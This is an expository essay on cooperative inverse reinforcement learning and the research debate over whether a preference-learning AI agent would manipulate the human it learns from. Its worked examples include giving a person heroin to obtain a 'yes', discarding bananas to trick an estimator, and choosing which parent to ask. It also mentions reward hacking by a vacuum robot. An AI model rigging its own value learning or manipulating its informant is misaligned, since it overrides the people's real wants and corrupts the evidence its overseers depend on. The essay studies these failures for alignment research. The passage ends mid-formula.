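# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when the human's answers depend on what the agent asks

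## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the human who answers

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of an AI system that works for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. The system has to learn this while acting, from what the person does and says. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting machines to pursue their users' real goals. Later papers mostly call the model an assistance game.

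The AI system in such a game is the agent, and the human is its informant, whose answers, choices or approval the agent learns from. Whether the model works depends heavily on how the agent infers the goal from what the informant says.

### Why learn a goal instead of writing it down

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score for how good it is. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent may meet. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward function and a training algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Even if the search works well, the policy is only as good as the reward function, and people are bad at writing reward functions. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt,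 so its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how designers usually develop a reward function. They start with a simple proxy for what they want, watch the agent find unintended behaviour that scores well, add a requirement to the reward function, and try again. This only catches failures that somebody notices. Researchers have therefore turned to agents that learn the reward function from people, because people can usually recognise a clean kitchen even if they could never write down what makes it clean. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, the human's feedback becomes a target for optimisation.

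In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older way to learn a reward function, an agent watches a person act, assumes that the person is acting more or less optimally, and infers which reward function would make those actions the best ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this as a way to build a helpful machine. The first is that an agent that adopted the reward function it inferred would try to get coffee for itself after watching people get theirs in the morning. This is easy to fix by having the agent maximise the human's reward. The second is that IRL treats the human as acting alone and the learner as a spectator, which leaves no room for teaching or asking questions. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of how to make it. A better teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a better learner would ask what an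 unfamiliar button does.

### The game, piece by piece

CIRL puts both of them into one game. Its parts are these:

- S, the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the agent. Asking a question can be an action, and so can answering one.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two take those actions in state s.
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The actual one, θ, is the hidden quantity that fixes which reward function is the human's. Only the human observes it, and it stays the same throughout the game.
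- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which counts equally for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the starting state and of θ. Both players know them, and they serve as the agent's prior, its beliefs before it has any evidence.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A starting state and a θ are drawn at random, and the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose an action, each sees the other's action, and the world moves to its next state. The aim is to find a pair of policies that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

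In CIRL, the human and the agent share a reward, so the agent has no separate goal. Economists have long studied a similar pair, the employer and the employee, but employees have wants of their own and the employer must find incentives to match. The only difficulty between the CIRL players is that the human knows the reward function and the agent does not. The reward function doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but both arise because a better-informed agent increases the reward the two players share.

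When two players must plan together on different information, the worst-case computation normally grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that CIRL is easier. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. Before each move, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if you want soup, do this; if you want a sandwich, do that". The human follows the part of the rule that applies. The problem now has a single decision-maker and one hidden variable, which makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the planner cannot see part of the state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility, and revises it as observations come in.

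It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ. The agent can discard the conversation and keep only its current probabilities for θ, which is convenient for the designer. But it also means that if the agent updates its belief wrongly, nothing in the policy corrects the mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that the optimal policy pair is the best the human and agent could do if they had agreed on everything in advance, and that nobody can program the human to follow their part of it.

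### Why the human teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to prove that doing whatever is most useful at each step, and letting the agent draw its conclusions, is sometimes not the human's best policy. The human goes first and makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Then the agent makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1.

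Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. A human who ignores the agent makes two staples, worth 1.02. The agent infers that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the agent's are worth 4.1 more. Counting the output of both, making two staples leads to a total value of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The human should switch from two staples to one of each where these totals are equal, so one of each is the right signal for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, although a human acting as if alone would choose it only at θ = 1/2.

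Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in bigger games. In one, a human and an agent cook together. The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) and cannot say which. Each player adds one ingredient or nothing per turn, and the pair earns 1 if they make the right dish. The agent begins with meat. Under IRL, the human picks at random among the currently useful ingredients, and since bread is useful for both dishes, the agent often learns little. In the CIRL solution, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the agent can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have added tomatoes. Across versions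 of the game with different numbers of recipes, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues could solve these games because the human knows θ, which lets the planner compute what the human would do in response to a given agent plan. Without this shortcut, the coordinator has to consider every rule that assigns the human an action for each recipe, and with four possible actions and six recipes there are already 4⁶ = 4,096 of them. With three recipes, the shortcut cut the solving time from 394 seconds to about a tenth of a second. It also let them drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational and use, for instance, the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but not always.

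Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some encouraging signs that real people teach like this. This matters because an agent interprets waiting as "sandwich" only if it expects the human to teach. In their simulations, pairs with a teaching human got the dish right more than 90% of the time, even when the human made mistakes. When the human did not teach, pairs got it right about 70% of the time with a rational human and about 40% with an error-prone one.

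### Tea or coffee

A smaller example shows how the agent handles an answer. A person wants a drink, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The agent can ask first, which subtracts 0.1 for bothering the person. The person answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever drink they want. The rest of the time, they mumble or the agent mishears.

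Serving tea at once yields 0.6 on average. To calculate what asking yields, the agent needs an answer model, which is its assumed probability of each answer given θ, the question and the situation (a likelihood function, in statistics). Here the model is just the 90% figure. The agent will hear "tea" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The person wants tea and says so with probability 0.54, so hearing "tea" raises the agent's belief in tea to 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. Hearing the other answer lowers it to 0.06/0.42, or 0.14.

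| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Belief in tea afterwards | Drink served | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea" | 0.58 | 0.93 | tea | 0.93 |
| "Coffee" | 0.42 | 0.14 | coffee | 0.86 |

The agent now serves the right drink 90% of the time. Subtracting the 0.1 penalty for asking leaves 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it would get without asking, so the agent asks. It asks only once, because a second answer of the same quality could not change the drink after "tea", and after "coffee" it would add only about 0.04, less than the penalty. Asking once and then stopping both follow from this arithmetic, without any instruction to be curious or to avoid pestering people.

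Now average the two beliefs, each weighted by its chance: 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.6. That is the belief the agent started with, and it is no accident. The rule is conservation of expected evidence: a Bayesian's average belief after a question, as it predicts it beforehand, equals its belief now. The name comes from Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007); textbooks have the same fact as the law of total expectation or of iterated expectations, names that LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a glossary entry, also gives. The proof is one line, because the probability of tea is bound to equal the probability of "tea and says tea" plus the probability of "tea and says coffee":

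P(tea) = P(tea | says "tea") × P(says "tea") + P(tea | says "coffee") × P(says "coffee")

The line holds for any question and any answer model. So an agent that would find tea easier to make cannot choose a question that will, on average, make it more confident that the person wants tea. If one answer would raise that confidence, the other must lower it, and by more if it is the less likely of the two. As Yudkowsky puts it, one can only seek evidence to test a theory, never to confirm it. Asking lets the agent act differently after each answer, which is useful only when the answers carry information about θ.

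This is the best reason to think a well-built CIRL agent would have no motive to meddle with its informant. But the rule has two qualifications that matter here. Yudkowsky states it for a *fixed* proposition, and the average in it is the one the agent itself predicts.

### What the sums take for granted

The person in the example knows which drink they want, and in the general model, the human observes θ. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, the reward function that the agent is trying to estimate does not exist, and being uncertain about which reward function a person has is different from being uncertain whether they have one. Even if he is wrong, a person who has never considered the matter will still say "tea" or "coffee" when asked, and the agent will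 record the answer as evidence of a preference that existed before the question.

The person also wants the same drink after the question as before it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, and the conservation rule depends on this. If a conversation about coffee can make someone want coffee, the agent's question can change both the agent's belief and the person's preference, and the rule covers only the change in belief.

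The answer model also has to be right for every question the agent might ask and every situation in which it might ask. Suppose the agent could also say "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", and this person politely says yes to that whatever they want. An agent whose answer model includes the politeness learns nothing from a yes. Its belief would stay at 0.6 and the question would yield 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it does not ask. An agent that applies the 90% figure to this question too expects 0.8 from asking. It hears yes every time, raises its belief that the person wants tea to 0.93, serves tea, and is right six times in ten, for a true yield of 0.5.

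The second agent still satisfies the conservation rule. It assigned a 42% chance to hearing no, and the average of its predicted beliefs after the answer was 0.6, as the rule requires. Only someone who knew the person's manners could have predicted that the belief would end at 0.93. Conservation of expected evidence checks whether an agent's beliefs are consistent with each other, and an agent with a wrong model of the person's answers can pass that check.

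An agent can learn more when the human's answers depend on what it does. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a human who walks through a maze towards a target that the agent does not know, while the agent decides which doors to unlock. The human's path depends on the doors, so the agent influences the evidence it learns from. By choosing its mazes well, it learns the reward function much better than it could by watching walks through a single maze. But the agent in this study knows how the human responds to an open door, either optimally or with Boltzmann-style errors. Without that knowledge, control over the maze would let the agent manipulate the evidence.

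### The framework in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers studied assistance games in toy problems with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied them to a version of the building game Minecraft in which the assistant helps a human build a house without seeing the human's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because almost any block it placed early in training was wrong. The AssistanceZero algorithm, which extends the Go and chess program AlphaZero, trains a neural network to predict both the goal and the human's next action, then plans with those predictions. Human players rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

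Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour in a game about stacking blocks. The models that assumed people maximise reward predicted real players badly. Models trained on recordings of five people did much better, and the best assistants came from combining such imitation with planning. The formal definition has the human's action depend only on the current state and θ, but a model that also used earlier events in the game predicted people better than one that did not. The simple form of the answer model therefore did not fit real people, even in this game. Part of the improvement arises because a model that uses earlier events can infer how skilled a particular player is, so it does not prove that the assistant was changing anyone's behaviour.

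*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play many rounds and must work out their signals as they go. It gives the first efficient algorithms that guarantee the pair will earn, over time, about 1 − 1/e (roughly 63%) as much per round as the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two complexity classes that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. The human's preference may change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. The paper also proves that if preferences can react to what the players have done, there are games in which every learning algorithm keeps falling further behind. With three possible preferences and two signals, the loss is at least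 a sixth of a point per round, where a perfect round earns 1. The proof uses an adversary who picks the worst preference each round. People's preferences don't usually change that way, so the result rules out a general guarantee but is weak evidence about ordinary changes of mind.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much can depend on how the agent interprets a single action. A human and an agent have begun a small block structure that could become one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human, who wants A, puts a block at the side. An IRL agent reasons that a person who wanted A would certainly do this and that a person who wanted B would do it half the time. If its prior probability for A was b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one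 third, this is less than one half, so the agent puts its own block on top and completes B. The agent would also have completed B if the human had started on top, so the human has no way to get shape A built.

An agent that expects the human to teach it interprets the same move differently. It reasons that a person who wanted B could have made that clear by building on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean A and is certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is optimal in games of this kind, where the human can signal clearly without giving anything up. They acknowledge a concern from earlier work that an agent which expects teaching may be more sensitive to error if the human is not teaching, but reply that it at least remains responsive to what the human does. That seems fair for the block game, where the alternative is an agent that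 the human cannot steer at all, though being responsive does not ensure that the agent interprets the human correctly.

Laidlaw and colleagues make a larger claim for assistance games, which is that they remove the incentive to deceive. Today's chatbots learn largely from people's ratings of their replies, so a reply that fools the rater scores as well as one that helps. In an assistance game, they argue, this incentive goes away because the payoff depends on θ and not on the rating. The argument is strong for training, where the designers choose θ and can score the agent against it. In use, however, the agent never sees θ and has to interpret the human's answers through an answer model that somebody had to supply. Researchers have argued for years over whether such an agent might still manipulate its informant. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent can change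 the expected result of the process by its choice of actions. The underlying question is what happens when the human's answer depends on what the agent asks, which doesn't come up in the example of the tea drinker with the steady 90%.

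## Would a CIRL agent drug a person to get a yes?

Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a CIRL agent has the same incentive to manipulate its informant as any other agent whose goal depends on what it learns. If the agent can predict and steer what people do, it can get a person to confirm that some easy reward function is theirs. Several other AI safety researchers disagreed, and the debate, much of it about heroin, continued on and off until 2020.

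Someone who has never taken heroin will say no if asked whether they want some, but will say yes if given heroin first. Armstrong later added that some wordings of the question would turn the no into a yes and others the yes into a no, and that the no is easier to reverse. These are assumptions for the sake of argument, but they are not far-fetched, and an agent could learn them by reading about people, without drugging anyone. Would a CIRL agent that knew all this give a person heroin, hear the yes, and keep supplying the drug because it believed it was doing its job?

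### An agent with no reason to give the drug

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a CIRL agent would not drug a person to get a yes. Taylor answered Armstrong with an example of an agent that treats the person's reward function as fixed, as CIRL does, and does not give the person heroin.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 40% to the person liking heroin. Its answer model has people report their own taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without is worth 0. Giving the drug is then worth

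0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1

and it brings no extra information, because the agent expects an equally good answer either way. So the agent does not give it.

If the agent can also act on the answer, it does better with these figures by asking first. It expects to hear yes 44% of the time: 32% from people who like heroin and say so, and 12% from people who dislike it and misreport. Supplying heroin only after a yes has an expected value of 0.32 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 1. Giving a dose before the question would reduce that value by 1 and add no benefit.

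Taylor acknowledges that this agent is mistaken about heroin. It expects most drugged people to say no, when in fact they will say yes. The mistake protects them, because an agent that doesn't know the drug produces a yes can't plan to use it for that purpose. But the protection ends with the first dose, because if the person somehow got heroin anyway and then said yes, the agent's belief that they like it would rise from 0.40 to 0.32/0.44, or 0.73, and it would value the next dose at about 2.3. Taylor claims only that the agent would not set out to manipulate someone into liking heroin, and grants that an agent which had already done so would go on to confirm that they want it.

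Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, generalised the point in the same discussion. Suppose the designers wrongly tell the agent that people are perfectly reliable about what they like, and the agent could easily cause a person to say that they like death. The agent would learn from this statement only if it didn't recognise its own part in producing it, but then it would have no reason to produce it. If it did recognise its part, it would discount the statement. Christiano could find no case in between, however bad the model: "I literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior."

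Christiano allowed two exceptions. In the first, designers write down directly what the agent should conclude from each answer, without modelling how preferences produce answers. Armstrong had described such a robot, which must deliver to a person's home or office. The office takes more energy to reach, and the robot's goal is home delivery if the person says "home" when asked, so the robot gains by forcing the person to say "home". In the second, designers use a model in which the agent's actions cause the preferences themselves. Christiano thought that nobody would do either, since anyone already writing a causal model of preferences and answers will naturally put the preferences first. Armstrong replied that most proposals for learning values break this condition, and that it is hard to meet.

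Taylor then tried to reconstruct the manipulative agent Armstrong had in mind, and arrived at one with two models of the same person. One model predicts the person's answers, including that a drugged person says yes. The other interprets those answers, and treats them as 80% accurate even when the person is drugged. With the figures above, this agent predicts that giving the drug will produce a yes, which will raise its belief to 0.73. It scores the dose at about 2.3, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so it gives the drug. It also violates conservation of expected evidence, because its belief is 0.40 even though it can already predict that giving the drug will raise it to 0.73. Taylor objected that this is not CIRL and that nobody had recommended it as a way to learn human values. Christiano asked why anyone would use two models when one could both predict and interpret the answers.

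### A controller and its estimator

Rohin Shah reached a similar diagnosis in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020, while discussing a paper by Armstrong and colleagues that warns of agents manipulating their own learning. In Shah's example, a robot must find out whether Alice prefers apples or bananas. Its designers have fixed an update rule by which the robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and they train it to score well on the inferred preference. Apples are rigid and easier to grip, so the robot learns to throw the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple because there is nothing else, and the robot infers that she likes apples.

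An example with invented numbers shows why a single Bayesian agent would not do this. Suppose the robot starts out 50–50 on whether Alice prefers apples or bananas, succeeds in fetching an apple 90% of the time and a banana 50% of the time, and gets a reward of 1 for fetching the fruit she prefers. If it leaves both fruits out and sees which one she takes, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If it throws the bananas away, its expected reward under the fixed rule is 0.9, so a robot trained on that rule throws them away. A Bayesian robot knows that Alice would then take the apple whichever fruit she prefers, so its belief stays at 50–50. It expects only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from throwing the bananas away, so it leaves them out.

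Shah calls the part that chooses actions the controller and the part that infers the reward function the estimator. A controller trained against a fixed estimator learns to trick it. In an assistance game, the designers look for the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior. This is roughly like training both parts at once, so the controller has no information that the estimator lacks.

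Shah also made this argument briefly in the comments on Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* (2020). A CIRL game contains a true reward function by construction, so one can always view an optimal policy as acting on Bayesian beliefs about that function. Bayesian beliefs obey conservation of expected evidence. Rigging the learning process would violate that rule, so no optimal policy rigs it.

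This theorem is about the game, and Shah noted that an agent can still do harm if the game models people wrongly. If a game models the world well but assumes that people make only random, Boltzmann-style errors, an agent with an optimal policy for that game might give someone heroin to check whether they like it, conclude that they love it, and keep giving them large amounts. The result is terrible, but in Shah's view the agent is mistaken about what the person wants and did not give the drug to make its own estimator output an easy goal.

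Armstrong answered that this holds only as long as the agent can't predict heroin's effects. An agent that can predict them will expect people given heroin to ask for more. Its answer model interprets such requests as meaning that people like heroin, so the agent will conclude that supplying it is an efficient way to satisfy them. The agent can reach this conclusion without a separate, less capable estimator, because its controller and estimator have the same information and interpret it the same way.

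### A reward function that fits both answers

Armstrong had already described such an agent in 2016, in a reply to Taylor titled *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*. The agent has a single model of the person and treats their reward function as a fixed fact.

The agent either forces heroin on the person or doesn't. Afterwards, the person does one of five things, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The agent considers five simple reward functions, one for each of these behaviors. Under a strong liking, being given heroin is worth 2 and not being given it is worth −2, while under a mild dislike the values are −1 and 1. The agent also considers twenty compound reward functions, each of which combines one attitude if the agent forces heroin on the person with a different attitude if it doesn't. The answer model is that people act rationally on whatever reward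 function they have.

Before it has learned much, the agent assigns a 45% probability each to strong and mild dislike. Even if the remaining 10% all went to strong liking, forcing the drug would be worth −0.9 − 0.45 + 0.2 = −1.15 and holding back would be worth 1.15, so the agent holds back.

The agent makes a worse choice if it learns how people behave before it decides. It learns that a person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while a person left alone will moderately avoid it. If people are rational, only one of the 25 reward functions fits both facts, the compound one in which the person strongly likes heroin if it is forced on them and mildly dislikes it if it isn't. Forcing the drug is now worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the agent forces it.

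Christiano's dilemma assumes that an agent will discount an answer it knows it has influenced. Armstrong's agent escapes the dilemma. It knows it has influenced the answer but believes it anyway, because it takes the influence to be part of what the person wants. Armstrong gave another example under the earlier post. If you threaten someone with a gun and tell them to report that they are maximally happy, an agent with a sensible model of people would conclude that they are lying, while an agent that assumes people are rational would conclude that people enjoy being threatened in this way.

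The agent also doesn't break the conservation rule. Its belief about the reward function is the same whether or not it gives the drug, so it isn't giving the drug to change that belief. In that sense Christiano and Shah are right about it. But an observer who thinks heroin overwrites what people want would say the agent is replacing a person's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong thinks the answer model is wrong. In a better model, a drugged person seeks more heroin whatever their reward function is, so the seeking is not evidence about it. The only evidence would then be the person's refusal beforehand, and the agent would not give the drug.

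### Comparing life with and without the drug

Armstrong's result depends on comparing 2 with 1. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* questioned this comparison because the person doesn't choose whether the agent drugs them, so their later behavior doesn't show which situation they prefer. Subtracting 10 from the value of everything that happens after the drug would leave the person's behavior unchanged, but forcing the drug on them would then be worth −8, so the agent wouldn't do it. Armstrong replied that the model treats a strong craving as evidence of a large reward. The commenter asked why frantic seeking should show that having heroin is very good rather than that being without it is very bad.

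Another reader proposed a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody benefits from starting it, but anyone who has started is better off continuing. A rational person would refuse it at first and demand it later, as in the heroin case, and it would be wrong to give it to them. Yet Armstrong pointed out that the same formal structure can be harmless. If someone who is given a single sock goes looking for another, the agent did nothing wrong by giving them the first. So we can't tell from the pattern of answers whether the agent helped the person.

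Armstrong accepts much of this in a later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, which states the problem in the game's own terms. Let I be 1 if the agent takes some manipulative action, such as drugging or tricking the person, and 0 otherwise. Let R₀ be the reward function that the person pursues when left alone and R₁ the one they pursue after the manipulation. A person who behaves like this looks like someone who rationally maximises the compound reward

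R = I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₀

The original definition of CIRL cannot express this R, because its rewards depend only on the current state and actions, while I depends on what the agent did earlier. If the designers extend the definition to cover whole histories, the agent can conclude that the person has known R all along and has been signalling it. Armstrong grants that such an agent is technically immune to bias, since it is only updating its belief about a fixed fact. But the agent's conclusion is false, because the person knows R₀, not R. The agent still chooses in practice between R₀ and R₁ by choosing whether to manipulate.

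A natural repair is to rescale the two halves of the compound reward R so that the agent expects about as much from either, which would remove the incentive. Armstrong doubts that there is a real distinction between compound and plain rewards. Define a mirror image of R, R′ = I × R₀ + (1 − I) × R₁. Then R₀ = I × R′ + (1 − I) × R, so the plain reward R₀ can itself be written as a compound of R and R′. The difficulty resembles the puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that means green before some date and blue afterwards. In a language that had only such colour words, the definition of "green" would need a date.

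The person might also tell the agent what they want before it acts. In the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Charlie Steiner observed that Armstrong's reasoning fits ordinary IRL better than CIRL. In CIRL, the person is trying to help the agent, so someone whose life would really go better on heroin would say so in advance. A refusal is then strong evidence against the compound reward, and an agent that asked first would have evidence that Armstrong's agent had no chance to get.

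The person can say "don't give me heroin", and the agent then has to take that into account. This seems to be the best defence of CIRL in the exchange, and Armstrong conceded that it makes CIRL slightly safer. But an agent that predicts people well can already tell when they would refuse. It can fit a more elaborate reward function, in which heroin is bad for a person who has been asked about it and good for a person who gets it unasked. An agent that believed this would have a reason not to ask. Since the wording of the question can reverse either answer, a reward function that makes every answer rational must also depend on the wording.

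### What the prior decides

"This person wants heroin as long as you don't ask" is an absurd thing to believe about anyone. Whether the agent believes it depends on the prior, and a simplified example shows how much. The numbers are only an illustration. The agent considers two explanations of the facts about heroin and assigns a prior probability p to the first:

| Explanation | Answer if asked first | Answer after the drug | Value of giving the drug |
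|---|---|---|---|
| The person likes heroin once given it | no | yes | +1 |
| The person dislikes heroin, and the drug distorts the answer | no | yes | −1 |

Holding back is worth 0 under both. Whatever the agent asks, and whether or not it gives the drug first, both explanations predict the same answer with certainty. Bayes' rule therefore gives

p × 1 / (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1) = p

The agent could interview a million people before and after giving them heroin and still have the probability p it started with. Giving the drug is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive when p is more than one half. Given the same evidence, an agent with p = 0.6 drugs everyone and an agent with p = 0.4 drugs no one. Both agents are perfectly Bayesian, and neither can rig what it learns, because no action changes its belief.

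One half is the threshold only because the two stakes are equal. If giving the drug gains g under the first explanation and loses l under the second, the agent gives it when p is above l/(g + l). With a gain of 20 and a loss of 1, the threshold is just under 5%. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out a general version in which the agent can make the person pursue any reward function it chooses. The agent assigns a small probability, ε, to the person really wanting whatever they pursue after this treatment. It will then look for a new goal that is very easy to achieve and does little damage to the old one, and ε times the gain can outweigh the expected damage. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a small probability. The designers therefore have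 to make the compound reward unlikely in proportion to what the agent could gain if it were true.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference can't be relied on to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. So an agent can't rely on it to choose "heroin distorts people's judgement" over a reward function with clauses about who asked what and when, even though the first explanation sounds much simpler.

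They describe a person by two things, a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's biases. An agent that knows exactly how the person would act in every situation still has to divide this behaviour into the two parts. Any reward function at all will fit, given a suitable planner. To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as short as any can be:

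- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and 0 for anything else.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational. They hate everything they do, and choose it because they always do the worst thing.
- The person wants nothing, and the behaviour just happens.

Each of these explanations takes the person's behaviour and adds a few lines of code. Any correct explanation has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases, which are very detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what people want has to include the strength of this bias for each good. The assumption that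 people are always right, which led the agent to heroin, doesn't require any of this information.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that fits equally well. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner minimise it instead of maximise it gives identical behaviour, with a program that is hardly any longer. But this version implies that the person wants the reverse of everything. Daniel Filan raised this case with Shah on the podcast AXRP (2020), and Shah agreed that a system that learns only to match human behaviour produces nonsense without additional assumptions.

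The proof for the absurd pairs makes the reasonable assumption that a few basic operations are short in the programming language used. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation must be much longer than these pairs. They argue informally that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person from day to day, and that nobody has yet found a simple method for making them. The conjecture is plausible, and the sign-reversing trick works without it.

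The other side was already partly familiar with these problems. In the first reply to Armstrong's 2016 post, Taylor had written that people might like apples, or might only act as if they did because they are irrational, and that no amount of data might be enough to tell which. Armstrong had worried there that an agent could settle on a model in which the hypothalamus is the real human and the rest of the brain is complicated noise. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) later argued that, in practice, neither people's statements nor their choices are enough to identify their preferences, because people often don't say what they really want, and irrelevant changes in how a choice is presented can alter what they choose.

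People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. In the heroin case, most would say that the refusal counts and the later yes doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these didn't come from observation alone. An agent could have them too if someone managed to write them down.

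### Where the two sides ended up

By 2020, Armstrong and Shah had little left to dispute about the mathematics. Armstrong accepted that an agent can't rig what it learns if its prior and updates concern facts it can't influence. Shah argued that an optimal policy doesn't rig learning relative to the game's own prior, and had never claimed that writing down an assistance game makes an agent safe. A bad prior or update rule can still lead to bad outcomes, as the Alignment Newsletter also says. Shah agreed that an agent that considers every possible reward function and assumes people are rational would be strange and probably unsafe.

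They also agreed on roughly what the agent needs. A prior over preferences is of little use unless something connects preferences to behaviour, so Armstrong asked in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* for one joint prior over what people want and how they act on it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CIRL paper's first author, was apparently thinking along the same lines in 2016. A commenter on Armstrong's original post reported conversations with him about agents that weigh hypotheses about the reward function and human psychology together.

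Christiano and Armstrong still disagreed about where the fault lies. Christiano doubted that anyone would build a good enough model of how answers relate to preferences, but thought critics should then criticize the model rather than the Bayesian method. Armstrong thought the model was almost the whole problem, and that calling the method Bayesian can hide this. An agent that starts at 50–50 between two reward functions and updates on whatever the programmer says appears to have a prior and to learn from evidence, but it can still choose its own goal if it can influence what the programmer says.

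## The child who can choose which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues propose two mathematical tests for telling whether an agent is learning its goal or choosing it. In their example, the agent is a child who asks one of its parents which career to pursue.

The child is unsure whether to adopt the reward function R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Success comes more easily in banking, so a child who adopts R_B gets a reward of 10, and one who adopts R_D gets 1. The child can ask its mother (M) or its father (F), but not both. The parent answers "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), and the child permanently adopts the matching reward function.

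There are only four possible histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. If ρ stands for the child's learning process, the rule that turns a history into probabilities over reward functions, then

P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1

P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

This rule never changes. Whether it amounts to learning depends on ξ, the child's prior over four possible families (BB, BD, DB and DD, with the mother's answer first). This prior covers only what the two parents would say, whereas the heroin cases depended on a prior over human psychology.

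### A child who already knows the answers

Suppose the child is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". It will get a reward of 10 if it asks its mother and 1 if it asks its father, so it asks its mother and in doing so chooses its own career.

To turn this into a test, Armstrong and colleagues average reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each history, so one can add two of them or take half of each. After a history h, the expected reward function is

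e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

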